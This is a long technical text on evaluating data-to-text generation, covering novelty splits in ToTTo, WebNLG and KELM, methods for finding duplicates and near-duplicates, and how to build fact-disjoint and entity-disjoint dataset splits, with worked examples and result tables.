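ToTTo is a dataset of Wikipedia tables with some cells highlighted, and the task is to write one sentence about those cells. Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) divided its 7,700 test examples by their table headings. An example belongs to the overlap subset if its exact set of headings occurs in training, and to the non-overlap subset otherwise. To make the subsets roughly equal in size, they removed about 11,000 training examples whose headings were rare in training and also occurred in the development or test data. That left 3,853 test examples with overlap and 3,847 without.

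This is a different kind of novelty from any in WebNLG. One of the tables lists the results of the sprinter Gabriele Becker under headings such as year, competition, position and event, and many other athletes' pages could have a table with the same headings. Whether an example is in the overlap or the non-overlap subset therefore doesn't determine whether the person it describes occurs in training. A high score on the non-overlap subset supports the claim that a model generalises to new kinds of table, but not that it generalises to new people.

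| Model | BLEU, overlap | BLEU, non-overlap | Faithful outputs, overlap | Faithful outputs, non-overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-to-BERT, pre-trained on books and Wikipedia | 52.7 | 35.1 | 81.1% | 66.6% |
| BERT-to-BERT, pre-trained on books | 52.7 | 34.8 | 78.7% | 74.2% |
| Pointer-generator (copy mechanism) | 50.6 | 32.2 | | |
| Human references | | | 96.5% | 91.4% |

All three models scored about 18 BLEU points lower on the non-overlap subset, whose tables have new headings. Raters counted an output as faithful if the table or a reference supported everything in it. Even the human references scored 5 points lower on faithfulness in this subset. The faithfulness score of the model pre-trained only on books fell by slightly less than that, which is no evidence that new headings caused the drop. Perhaps these tables are harder to describe or to judge.

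The score of the model that had also been trained on Wikipedia fell by 14.5 points. The test sentences are edited versions of Wikipedia sentences, so recall of the originals may explain the drop, but Parikh and colleagues didn't test this.

### How much of a loss comes from novelty?

Nikiforovskaya and Gardent (2024), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph-to-text Generation Models for English and Russian*, tried to measure novelty by degree. They used KELM, a large collection that pairs facts from Wikidata, a public database, with machine-written texts. One new test set, KELM-E, has 2,126 inputs that contain unseen entities but only relations found in WebNLG's training and development data. Another, KELM-E+P, has 1,311 inputs with unseen entities and relations, grouped into five bands by the share of unseen elements, from 50–60% to 90–100%.

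They then tested models trained on WebNLG. The English models scored between 5 and 20 BLEU points lower than on the original WebNLG test sets, and the Russian models between 31 and 45 points lower.

About 72% of the original English test inputs already have new entities or come from new categories, so the English models' scores on that set already included part of the drop in performance. By contrast, the original Russian test set has only categories seen in training, and by GEM's count only 4 of its 1,102 inputs have entirely new subjects and objects.

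New names are also harder to handle in Russian output. An English system can copy "Nie Haisheng" from the input, but a Russian system has to convert the same Latin letters into a Cyrillic spelling it may never have seen. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent found outputs that left names untranslated or mixed the two alphabets. Some of the drop in Russian performance therefore comes from failing to translate names, and is weak evidence of whether the model had memorised facts.

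The new test sets differ from the old ones in other ways that could also change the scores.

A T5 model wrote the KELM reference texts. Fourteen annotators who had passed a qualifying test checked the English texts against the facts, and the researchers kept 3,438 of 7,967 pairs, which should have removed most of the wrong references. Each KELM input has one reference, while WebNLG's English test inputs have almost three on average, which probably lowers BLEU on the KELM sets. But BLEU may also be biased upwards, because at least three of the four English systems were versions of T5 and their wording may match the references unusually well.

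The Russian references in both the old and new sets began as machine translations of the English texts. Crowdworkers corrected the old ones, and professional translators corrected the new ones. Translation itself can't explain the difference between the sets, though the change from crowdworkers to professionals might explain a little of it.

Models trained on DBpedia may not know how to word relations from a different database, such as Wikidata's "instance of". Nikiforovskaya and Gardent made two more Russian test sets from WebNLG's English test data, so these sets still start from DBpedia and the crowdworkers' texts. Scores also fell sharply on these, but less than on the KELM sets, so the new database and its machine-written texts probably account for only part of the KELM loss.

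The average input has 3.2 facts in WebNLG's English test set, 1.1 in KELM-E and 3.7 in KELM-E+P. KELM-E's smaller inputs should have made it easier, so input size can't explain the drop in scores there. The larger inputs in KELM-E+P may have added slightly to its drop. Input size also distorts comparisons between bands of inputs grouped by their share of unseen elements. Scores mostly fell as that share rose, but went up again in the 90–100% band, where 48% of inputs have a single fact.

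In GenBench's terms, the KELM sets are a full shift, because both the inputs and the way of writing references changed. The English loss of 5 to 20 points is therefore weak evidence of the effect of novelty alone. The Russian sets made from WebNLG are better evidence, though the reservation about names still applies.

BLEU itself adds some noise. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent read the five lowest-scoring outputs of each model on each test set and found that some were good paraphrases. Others had real errors, such as describing buildings as if they were people, with "was born" for "was built". Such errors were more common when relations or categories were new.

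A builder can avoid much of this uncertainty by drawing the familiar and unfamiliar test inputs from the same source, with the same number of references and a similar mix of input sizes. They can also run a system with hand-written rules on both sets, as the WebNLG organisers did. If its score also falls on the unfamiliar set, the inputs or references probably differ in something besides novelty.

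### Does a test need unseen relations?

Some researchers doubt that it is worth testing systems on relations absent from their training data, the hardest kind of novelty. In *Step-by-Step*, Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019) concentrated on the familiar part of the 2017 WebNLG test set. They argued that any realistic system could have at least a few example texts for each relation it needs, so there is little reason to make it invent wording for new ones. They also thought familiar relations were hard enough. On 139 familiar inputs containing 440 facts, their own strong neural system left out 41 facts, expressed 39 wrongly, and added or repeated 29. A version that first planned the order of the facts left out 6, expressed 17 wrongly, and added or repeated 3.

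The argument about cost is convincing for a fixed database. Three example texts for each of the 372 relations in WebNLG's training data would be just over 1,100 texts, and the football league would need fewer than a hundred. The WebNLG organisers similarly wrote a template for FORGe for every relation in the challenge, including the new ones. The argument is less convincing for a system that must handle all of DBpedia, which has tens of thousands of possible relations.

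However, the argument applies only to relations, because nobody can write examples for players who haven't joined the league yet. The 2017 test set had no part that combined familiar relations with new entities, and nearly every subject in its familiar part had already occurred in the training or development data. By concentrating on that part, Moryossef and colleagues also excluded most of the new entities from their test. Their system did worse on the rest of the test set, where 66.7% of sentences mentioned every entity in the plan, compared with 98.9% on familiar categories. The new categories also had new relations, so these figures don't show which kind of novelty caused the drop. The 393 inputs that the organisers added in 2020, with new entities from familiar categories, fit the argument better than the part Moryossef and colleagues used.

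Hupkes and colleagues consider generalisation to new domains more often necessary in practice than generalisation to new grammatical structures, tasks or languages. They cite work on reviews of newly launched products and on texts from later years. A system used on such texts will have to handle new relations as well as new names.

Unseen relations can also be useful in a test even if a deployed system would never receive one. They help show whether a model uses the relation in its input or falls back on a stock phrase. One input from the 2017 unseen part gives the date the ship AIDAstella was christened. DualEnc wrote that the ship "was inaugurated" on that date, and T5 wrote that it "was christened". But such a test is only fair if the relation's name makes its meaning clear, because even a careful human writer might misinterpret an obscure name.

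In Hupkes and colleagues' GenBench taxonomy, Moryossef and colleagues' concern would count as practical, since it is about what a working system needs. The motivation is intrinsic if the question is whether a model has really learned to put facts into words. New entities with familiar relations seem the right main test for a fixed database, but testing a claim about arbitrary data also requires new relations and topics.

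In both cases, the builder should report each part separately, because the overall score depends on their proportions. Over the whole 2020 test set, the CycleGT system scored 44.6 BLEU and ORANGE-NLG scored 38.4. On familiar inputs alone, ORANGE-NLG scored higher, 59.3 to 47.4.

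## Finding and removing duplicates and near-duplicates

Whichever kind of novelty a builder chooses to test, duplicates and near-duplicates have to be removed first. If the training data contain a test profile of a supposedly new footballer with only a comma moved, that profile doesn't test how the model handles new footballers. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) recommends removing duplicates before splitting the data. Cleaning each part separately after the split misses duplicates shared between the training and test sets, because it never compares examples across the two.

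### Normalising, grouping and hashing

Normalisation removes differences that don't matter, usually by converting text to lower case and making spaces and punctuation uniform. The facts in each input also need a fixed order, because inputs that list the same facts in a different order are duplicates.

Normalisation can remove differences that matter. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace dates, prices and other numbers with placeholders so that web pages made from the same template match. In a data-to-text dataset, this would make "born in 1923" and "born in 1932" identical, even though the year may be what the model has to get right.

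Next, the builder groups all the texts for one input, so that they stay in the same part of the data.

Exact copies are easy to find with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always get the same number, and different texts almost never share one. A program goes through the data once and looks for repeated numbers. Comparing every example directly with every other would take about 1.3 billion comparisons for the 51,426 input-text pairs in E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions.

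Shimorina and Gardent found 1,430 identical input-text pairs in E2E, nearly 3% of the total, and deleted them. The E2E organisers had kept each input in only one split, so the duplicates gave some wordings extra weight but didn't put test examples in the training set.

Hashing misses any pair that still differs after normalisation. It seldom flags a pair wrongly, though Wang and colleagues point out that short texts can match without copying. For example, two crowdworkers may well write the same sentence about a birth date. This hardly matters for a benchmark, because the test sentence is in the training data either way.

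### Shared word sequences

Near-copies need a measure of similarity. The usual one is the Jaccard similarity of the runs of consecutive words in each text. If A and B are the two sets of runs, it is the number of runs in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

"The Plough is a cheap pub near Café Sicilia" and "The Plough is a cheap restaurant near Café Sicilia" each have eight pairs of consecutive words. Six pairs occur in both sentences and ten in at least one, so J is 0.6. With runs of five words, only one of the nine different runs, "The Plough is a cheap", occurs in both sentences, and J falls to 0.11.

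Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used five-word runs and a Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.8 to clean collections that consist mostly of long documents. The same setting would miss many near-copies in a generation dataset, because changing one word in the middle of a text affects five runs, which pushes the similarity below 0.8 unless the text has at least 49 words. Builders of sentence-level datasets need shorter runs or a lower threshold.

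The measure also flags texts that share a template but state different facts. Lee and colleagues found two travel pages with nearly the same wording, one for flights from Halifax to Basel and the other for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. Someone training a language model may want to remove one of them. But a benchmark builder who wants new entities with familiar relations may need such pairs, and should compare the facts before deleting anything.

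Whole-document similarity can miss a long passage that two otherwise different documents share. To find these passages, Lee and colleagues joined all the texts together and built a suffix array, an alphabetical list of every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. Identical passages end up next to each other, and the researchers removed repeats of at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). This method works poorly on short texts. In LM1B, a collection of single news sentences, 90% of the examples have fewer than 50 tokens and could not match even if they were identical.

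### MinHash and the chance of finding a pair

Calculating J for every pair takes too long in a large collection, so most large projects estimate it with MinHash. A hash function gives each run of words a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every distinct run in a pair of texts is equally likely to get the smallest number. The two texts have the same minimum only if that run occurs in both, which happens with probability J. The program repeats this with many hash functions and uses the fraction of matches as its estimate of J.

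Locality-sensitive hashing avoids comparing all the pairs. The program arranges the minima in r groups of b, and examines a pair of texts only if all b minima agree in at least one group. The minima in any one group all agree with probability J^b, so the probability of examining the pair is

P = 1 − (1 − J^b)^r.

Lee and colleagues used 450 groups of 20. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing, used 20 groups of 20. The formula gives very different results for the two settings:

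| Jaccard similarity | Chance of examining the pair, 450 groups | Chance of examining the pair, 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 21% |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | 93% |

Both settings are forms of MinHash deduplication, but the larger one finds almost every pair with a similarity of 0.8, while the smaller one finds about a fifth of them. A dataset's documentation should therefore give the number of bands (b) and the number of hashes per band (r) as well as the similarity threshold.

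The larger setting also picks up 30% of pairs at 0.7, so Lee and colleagues checked each candidate by calculating its actual Jaccard similarity and then its edit similarity. To get the edit similarity, they divided the number of token edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. A pair had to exceed 0.8 on both measures. They then linked matching pairs into clusters, the largest of which had 250,933 web pages. Two texts in a cluster may have little in common except their similarity to a third, so samples from large clusters are worth reading.

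Current projects mostly remove exact copies first, then use MinHash to find clusters of near-duplicates and keep one document from each. *AQL-Lite* (2026), on Arabic language models, and *K2-V2* (2025), on an open English-language model, both describe this process. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), running MinHash on graphics processors has cut the time for large collections from weeks to hours. An ordinary computer is enough for a dataset the size of WebNLG.

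### Setting the threshold by hand

No single similarity threshold separates duplicates from other pairs in every dataset, so the builder has to read sample pairs from several bands of similarity, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. Reading pairs above a proposed threshold shows which ones it wrongly flags as duplicates, but finding the duplicates it misses requires reading pairs below it too.

Lee and colleagues chose their 50-token limit partly by reading matches of 25 tokens, finding no false ones, and doubling the length to be safe. This was cautious, because they were going to delete the matching text, but a longer limit misses more duplicates. Someone building a dataset who is mainly worried about overlap between training and test data might have stayed at 25.

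They compared MinHash results at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 and published pairs with an edit similarity of almost exactly 0.8. One pair consists of similarly worded advertisements for parking near two different restaurants. Publishing such borderline cases lets other people disagree with the threshold. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) likewise lists 36 benchmark overlaps found only by approximate search, with the result of a manual check for each.

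### Paraphrases

A paraphrase can share almost no word sequences with the original, which is a particular problem for reworded questions in question answering. Dataset builders look for paraphrases with an embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, with 1 meaning the same direction.

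After running MinHash, *ManufactuBERT* embedded every document, grouped the embeddings into 1,000 clusters, and removed documents that were within a set distance of another in the same cluster. Searching only within clusters saves time but misses any near-duplicates that fall in different clusters.

High cosine similarity often means only that two texts have the same topic. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a language model's training data for items equivalent to problems in two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces. They had a second language model judge the pairs. Even above a cosine similarity of 0.8, only 60–85% of the pairs were real duplicates. They checked the second model's judgements against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates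 but missed about 30% of the CodeForces pairs they had labelled as partial matches.

Word-sequence methods found far fewer of the confirmed duplicates. MinHash combined with a search for shared 13-word runs found 0.09% of the CodeForces pairs and none of the MBPP pairs. This is probably an extreme case, because two programs can do the same thing with hardly any text in common.

The harm done by paraphrases is less clear. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) put altered copies of 100-token passages into the training data of four small language models. They measured how easily someone could tell from a model's probabilities that it had trained on the original passage. A copy with ten tokens replaced had 60–65% of the effect of an exact copy. Paraphrases, which they tested on one of the models, had 13–34% of the effect, and those that kept more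 of the original wording had a larger effect.

This evidence suggests that close copies matter most. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on rewritten problems from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, raised a model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, as much as training on exact copies did. The two results are compatible, since a model can do better on a problem without memorising its wording. Accuracy also rose by the same amount on MuSR problems left out of the training data, so the model had probably learned how to handle that kind of problem rather than particular answers.

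Paraphrases may also act more like exact duplicates as models get larger. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that a text and its translation change a capable model's parameters in similar directions, while a weaker model responds more to surface features such as the language. A similarity threshold that suits a small model may therefore leave too many near-duplicates in the data for a large one.

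### Deciding which copy to delete

When Lee and colleagues found the same text in two parts of a dataset, they kept the copy in the development or test data and deleted the one in training. This is usually the right choice for an existing benchmark, because the test set stays the same, so new scores remain comparable with old ones, and there is normally more training data to spare. If nobody has split the data yet, the builder can assign each whole cluster of near-duplicates to one part and delete only the exact copies.

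The filter between training and test data should be at least as strict as the one within the training data. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on checking factual claims, used a looser one in its embedding search. It removed a training claim if its cosine similarity was at least 0.70 to an earlier training claim or at least 0.90 to a held-out claim. The researchers wanted variety within the training data without changing the held-out distribution. But a training claim with a similarity of 0.85 to a test claim could stay, which weakens any conclusion about performance on new claims.

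Duplicates can also be marked instead of deleted. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a large collection of digitised books, mostly marks near-duplicate paragraphs and lets users decide whether to remove them. A benchmark can do the same for its test examples and report scores with and without the marked ones. In either case, the documentation should state how many examples each step removed or marked in each part.

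### What duplicates do to language models

Lee and colleagues searched for duplicates in four datasets for training or testing language models. The builders of two of these, C4 and RealNews, had already removed some duplicates with exact hashing.

| Collection | Training examples with a near-copy in training | Development examples with a near-copy in training |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 4.60% |
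| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 14.35% |
| LM1B (news sentences) | 4.86% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 0.72% |

They then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated 50-token passages. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the training data, 1.9% of the first model's output consisted of passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from training. For the other two, the figures were 0.19% and 0.14%.

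Duplicates also distorted the evaluation of existing models. Language models are usually measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Transformer-XL, trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.1 on development examples with a near-copy in training and 23.6 on the rest. This gap doesn't prove memorisation, because repeated text might simply be easier to predict. The C4 models provide a better comparison. Those trained on cleaned data did about as well as the original model on unique development examples but clearly worse on duplicated ones, so the original model's advantage seems to have come from having seen the copies.

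Removing duplicates reduced copying but didn't end it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested the same models again and confirmed the reduction, but warned that no method finds every copy, partly because "duplicate" has several valid definitions.

Later studies found that deduplicated data still contained much repetition. Wang and colleagues used MinHash to remove near-duplicate documents from a corpus, but lines that occurred more than once still made up 46% of the text. Their use of placeholders for numbers increases this figure. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a collection whose builders had removed nearly half of the original data as duplicates. For passages that still occurred 1,000 times, they estimated another 3,000 copies with about a tenth of the tokens changed. They chose these passages for their frequency, so the estimate doesn't describe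 ordinary text.

Dividing a collection into separate batches, or shards, to save memory can also leave copies undetected. Wang and colleagues calculate that if a program assigns each of C copies at random to one of N shards and deletes only repeats within a shard, the expected share left is (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). With ten shards and two copies, that is 90%. A benchmark builder should compare the whole test set with all of the training data.

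### The same input behind different texts

In data-to-text generation, two very different texts can describe the same input, so comparing the texts won't reveal that the input is duplicated. E2E and the basketball dataset RotoWire both had this problem.

Many E2E texts don't match their inputs. For example, one input places the coffee shop Cotto by the riverside, but a crowdworker wrote that it was in the city centre. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) kept the texts and wrote a program that corrected the inputs to match.

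Each original input appeared in only one part of the dataset, but some of the corrected inputs appeared in more than one. Dušek and colleagues therefore removed the training and development examples that overlapped with the test set.

| Part | Texts, original | Texts, corrected | Distinct inputs, original | Distinct inputs, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 42,061 | 33,525 | 4,862 | 8,362 |
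| Development | 4,672 | 4,299 | 547 | 1,132 |
| Test | 4,693 | 4,693 | 630 | 1,358 |

The training set lost 20% of its texts and the development set lost 8%. Anyone who corrects a dataset's inputs should therefore search for overlap again afterwards. Some overlap may remain in this dataset, because the program made at least one mistake in 39 of the 200 examples the researchers checked. The paper also doesn't mention comparing the training data with the development data.

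Scores on the original and corrected test sets aren't comparable. One system trained on the original data scored 66.4 BLEU on the original set and 39.2 on the corrected one. The test texts were the same, but the corrected set had about 3.5 references per input instead of 7.4, and its inputs were more varied.

RotoWire pairs the statistics of basketball games with journalists' summaries. *SportSett:Basketball* (Thomson, Reiter and Sripada, 2020) found that some games in an expanded version, RotoWire-FG, appeared in more than one part of the data, probably because the dataset's builders had collected summaries of the same game by different journalists. The original RotoWire had almost the same amount of overlap. Two journalists may describe the same game in quite different words, so the reliable check is to group the summaries by game.

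Grouping by game still leaves a problem, because summaries often mention a player's average over several recent games. If some of those games are in the training set, a system needs training data to describe a test game. Thomson and colleagues therefore built a new database, SportSett, and kept whole seasons together, with 2014–2016 for training, 2017 for development and 2018 for testing. This split also resembles real use, where a company would train a system on past seasons and run it on the next.

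Thomson and colleagues trained ten models on each of three splits: the original, the original without the games shared between training and test sets, and a split by season. Removing the shared games made no significant difference to BLEU. This is weak evidence that the overlap was harmless, because a model that had learned one journalist's summary of a game was then compared with another's, and BLEU barely measures whether the statistics are right. BLEU was significantly different, and apparently higher, for the split by season, but both the training and test games had changed. They drew no conclusion about which split was harder.

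### Distinct examples with the same facts

A dataset can pass all these checks even if every fact in the test set also appears in the training set. Suppose a training text reads "Test pilot Alan Bean, born on March 15 1932, studied at UT Austin" and a test text reads "Alan Bean was born on March 15 1932." Their inputs are different, and the texts share one of twelve distinct five-word runs, a Jaccard similarity of 0.08. A duplicate filter should keep both because neither is a copy of the other, but a model could still recall the birth date from the training text.

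## Building splits that share no facts or no entities

A fact-disjoint split keeps each fact in only one part of the dataset. If Alan Bean's birth date is in the test data, for example, a model can't have memorised it from the training examples. An entity-disjoint split is stricter and keeps each person, place or work in only one part. Both are harder to build than a random split, because most inputs contain several facts and each may also occur in other inputs.

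Assigning individual facts to parts at random wastes data, because the builder has to discard every input whose facts land in different parts. Suppose each fact has an 80% chance of going to training and a 10% chance of going to each of the other two parts. The facts of a three-fact input then all land in the same part with probability 0.8³ + 0.1³ + 0.1³, or about 51%, so the builder discards the other 49% of such inputs. For inputs with seven facts, the share discarded rises to about 79%.

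### Splitting by connected groups

It is better to assign whole groups of connected inputs:

1. Give every entity and every relation a single name.
2. Link any two inputs that share a fact (or, for an entity-disjoint split, an entity).
3. Find the connected groups. Two inputs are in the same group if a chain of links joins them, even if they have nothing in common themselves.
4. Assign each whole group to training, development or test data, starting with the largest, until the parts are close to their intended sizes.
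5. Look for relations that occur in the development or test data but not in training, and swap groups until there are none.
6. Compare the parts for facts per input, topics and reference texts per input, and swap more groups to even out the differences.
7. Search the finished files for shared facts or entities, in case of a mistake.

Two parts have no facts in common if and only if no link connects an input in one to an input in the other. Links never leave a group, so assigning each whole group to one part guarantees this. Splitting a group between parts would always leave them sharing a fact, unless the builder dropped some inputs. For step 2, a program can list the inputs that contain each fact and merge their groups as it goes, which avoids comparing every pair of inputs.

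Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, formally justify the method, using peptides (short chains of amino acids) as their example. They treat a dataset as a sample from many families of related examples, so a test of generalisation needs families that are absent from training. They have to infer these families by linking peptides with similar sequences, whereas facts are easier to work with because two facts either match or don't.

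Whole groups rarely fit the intended proportions. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026), on recordings that reuse parts of other recordings, points out that dividing the groups in a fixed ratio doesn't divide the examples in that ratio, because the groups differ in size. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (2025) proves that minimising the similarity between parts is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly, so it uses an approximate method. A benchmark builder could generate a few hundred random assignments, discard those that break a rule, and keep the one whose parts match best. The builder should do this before anyone trains a model, so that the scores can't influence the choice.

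Step 5 comes from Aharoni and Goldberg, who required every relation to occur in training when they divided WebSplit. It suits the claim that a system works for new facts whose relations it saw in training. A good argument for it is that, as Moryossef and colleagues point out, a real system can have a few example texts for each relation. A builder who wants to test a system on new relations would leave this step out.

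The rule is harder to follow when relations are rare. In *Text2KGBench*, Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues (2023) reused WebNLG for the opposite task, extracting facts from sentences. They put no fact in both training and test data, and tried to keep each relation's share the same in every part. Their category for universities has 46 relations in 156 sentences, so some relations probably occur in just one or two groups. If a relation occurs in only one group, that group has to go to training.

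### A worked example

Here are seven inputs about two invented people:

| Input | Facts |
|---|---|
| A | (Ada Bell, birthplace, Lund), (Ada Bell, occupation, pilot) |
| B | (Ada Bell, birthplace, Lund), (Lund, country, Sweden) |
| C | (Ada Bell, occupation, pilot) |
| D | (Omar Reyes, birthplace, Quito), (Omar Reyes, occupation, painter) |
| E | (Omar Reyes, birthplace, Quito), (Quito, country, Ecuador) |
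| F | (Omar Reyes, occupation, painter) |
| G | (Omar Reyes, residence, Lund) |

A and B both include Ada Bell's birthplace, and A and C both include her occupation. B and C have no fact in common, but A connects them, so A, B and C form one group. D, E and F form another group in the same way. G's only fact occurs nowhere else, so G is a group by itself.

Suppose the builder trains on A, B, C and G and tests on D, E and F. No fact occurs in both parts, and the three relations in the test data (birthplace, occupation and country) all occur in the training data too. G has to be in the training data because it is the only input with the relation "residence".

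However, Omar Reyes appears in both parts. A model could learn from G that he lives in Lund and add this to a sentence about his painting. The test would count that as an error, since his residence is not in any test input. But the test can't measure how well the model would write about a person who never appears in the training data.

For an entity-disjoint split, the builder links inputs that share an entity. G shares Lund with A and B, and Omar Reyes with D, E and F, so all seven inputs become one group. To keep the other six inputs and still have two parts, the builder must drop G, which leaves the dataset with no example of the relation "residence".

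### When everything joins into one group

Real datasets contain many inputs like G. A text about an airport in Texas and a text about an astronaut born in Ohio may both mention the United States, which links them to every other text that mentions it, including those about American buildings, universities and comic-book characters. A few country names like this could join most of WebNLG into a single group.

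Groups of linked passages can merge suddenly. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, examined six collections of mostly instructions. They linked passages with nearly the same wording, then passages from the same document, and then used both kinds of link together. The table gives the share of all passages in the largest group.

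| Collection | Linked by wording | Linked by document | Linked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| Human Know-How (how-to articles) | 0.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| OpenPI (how-to articles) | 1.9% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| X-WLP (laboratory protocols) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

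With either kind of link alone, Doc2Dial forms many small groups, but with both, all but about 380 of its 31,602 passages fall into one group. Zheng and Xu knew that MyFixit had this problem when they included it, so the table doesn't show how common the problem is. But a builder who keeps near-duplicate texts together, as well as inputs that share facts, is also combining two kinds of link and should check the size of the largest group.

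A useful check is the effective number of groups, which Zheng and Xu calculate as

N = 1 / Σ pⱼ²,

where pⱼ is the share of examples in group j. A hundred equal groups give 100, and one dominant group gives a number close to 1. For Doc2Dial with both kinds of link, N is 1.02.

The builder can break up a large group by dropping the examples that link its members. Lavertu and colleagues use a program to find communities, clusters with many links inside them and few to the outside. They assign whole communities to parts and then delete every training example that still has a link to a test example. On average, the three parts together kept about 8,870 of the original 11,059 peptides, a loss of one-fifth, although the researchers had expected to remove few. In data-to-text generation, dropping examples would also change the mix of inputs. An input with seven facts has more chances of a link than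 an input with one, so the longest inputs and those that combine topics would tend to be dropped first.

Separating only the subjects usually discards less data. In the worked example, the subjects are Ada Bell and Lund in A, B and C, and Omar Reyes and Quito in D, E, F and G. The builder can train on D to G and test on A to C, which keeps all seven inputs and still covers every relation in the test data. Lund appears in both parts, but in training it appears only as an object.

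A builder can also exempt frequent objects, such as countries, languages and occupations, and publish the list of exemptions. Dates and numbers should never count as entities, or two people born on the same day would be linked. With either remedy, the score measures how well a model writes about new subjects when some of the places and things in their descriptions are familiar. That is enough for the football league that wants player profiles, since most of its new players will come from countries already in the database.

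### One thing under several names

A program can't tell that two inputs share an entity if the entity has a different name in each. *VitaGraph* (2025), which describes a cleaned-up biomedical database, found that the original version stored some entities under several identifiers and some kinds of interaction under several relation names. The test data could therefore contain a link for one identifier while the training data contained the same link for its duplicate. Measured leakage between training and test data was about 66% for interactions between proteins and 19% for finding new uses for drugs.

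WebNLG's source data have the same problem. In an example on Hugging Face's *WebNLG* page, the original facts give Abner W. Sibal's service in the United States Army under both "branch" and "militaryBranch". The version crowdworkers saw has only "militaryBranch", so that version is better for linking. Some facts also occur in reverse, as in (Sweden, capital, Stockholm) and (Stockholm, capitalOf, Sweden). A fact-disjoint split should treat such a pair as one fact.

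If a dataset consists only of texts, such as news stories and summaries, the builder first needs entity linking, in which a program matches each name in a text to a database entry. The program has to recognise that "USA" and "the United States of America" are the same country, and that "Georgia" may be a country or an American state. If it misses a match, the same entity can end up in both training and test data. A false match joins unrelated groups, and Zheng and Xu point out that researchers who match database records have long known that one wrong link can spread through a chain. The builder can find false matches by reading a sample of the links in the largest group, and missed ones by searching for similar names in different parts of the split.

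### Fact-disjoint WebNLG

Shimorina and Gardent measured the effect of a fact-disjoint split on data-to-text generation. They re-split version 2 of WebNLG so that no fact occurred in more than one part, and kept the mix of input lengths close to the original. A test fact could reuse a subject, relation or object from training as long as the combination was new. The new split has 12,895 inputs for training, 1,594 for development and 1,606 for testing. The total is the same as before, so they dropped no inputs.

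They then trained an encoder-decoder network in four versions: plain, with a copy mechanism, with delexicalisation, and with both. They scored the output with BLEU. For 44 outputs from each model, one judge also marked whether the text correctly expressed each subject, relation and object in the input.

| Model | BLEU, original split | BLEU, fact-disjoint split | Correct items, original split | Correct items, fact-disjoint split |
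|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54 | 9 | 69% | 10% |
| Copying | 61 | 34 | 83% | 41% |
| Delexicalisation | 56 | 44 | 84% | 70% |
| Both | 56 | 48 | 87% | 77% |

The plain model's outputs on the new split were often nonsense. Given the facts about the Perth office tower 108 St Georges Terrace, it wrote that the coach of the Democratic Party in the United States was the British Conservative Party. Both delexicalised models described the tower correctly. The judge found repetition in half of the copying model's outputs.

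A single judge assessed only 44 inputs, and nobody else checked the judgements. But the hand count has an advantage over BLEU here, because Shimorina and Gardent chose inputs that were in both test sets. Each model answered the same inputs after training on different data, so harder test inputs can't explain the falls in the last two columns. The judge's results also closely matched BLEU across models and splits, with a rank correlation of 0.9, which Shimorina and Gardent attribute partly to the extreme differences between their models.

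### Unseen words or memorised facts?

The plain model lost 45 BLEU points. As with WebSplit, the loss could come from memorised facts that no longer helped or from names missing from the training vocabulary. Delexicalisation addresses both problems because the model doesn't see the names or have to write them. With delexicalisation and copying together, the loss was only 8 points. Putting the new facts into sentences was therefore not much harder, and most of the plain model's loss must have involved names.

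The copying model can still recall facts but can also write new names, so it helps to separate the two causes of that loss. It lost 27 points, compared with the plain model's 45, which suggests that missing words explain a good part of the plain model's loss. Memorisation may not account for all 27 points, because the copying model may also have failed to copy names it had never seen.

Shimorina and Gardent's second dataset shows that this happens. They made it from the E2E restaurant descriptions by holding out four of the 34 restaurant names, so these names occurred only in the test data.

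| Model | BLEU, original split | BLEU, four names held out | Correct items, original split | Correct items, four names held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56 | 52 | 82% | 72% |
| Copying | 68 | 57 | 96% | 83% |
| Delexicalisation | 67 | 72 | 96% | 96% |
| Both | 68 | 72 | 97% | 94% |

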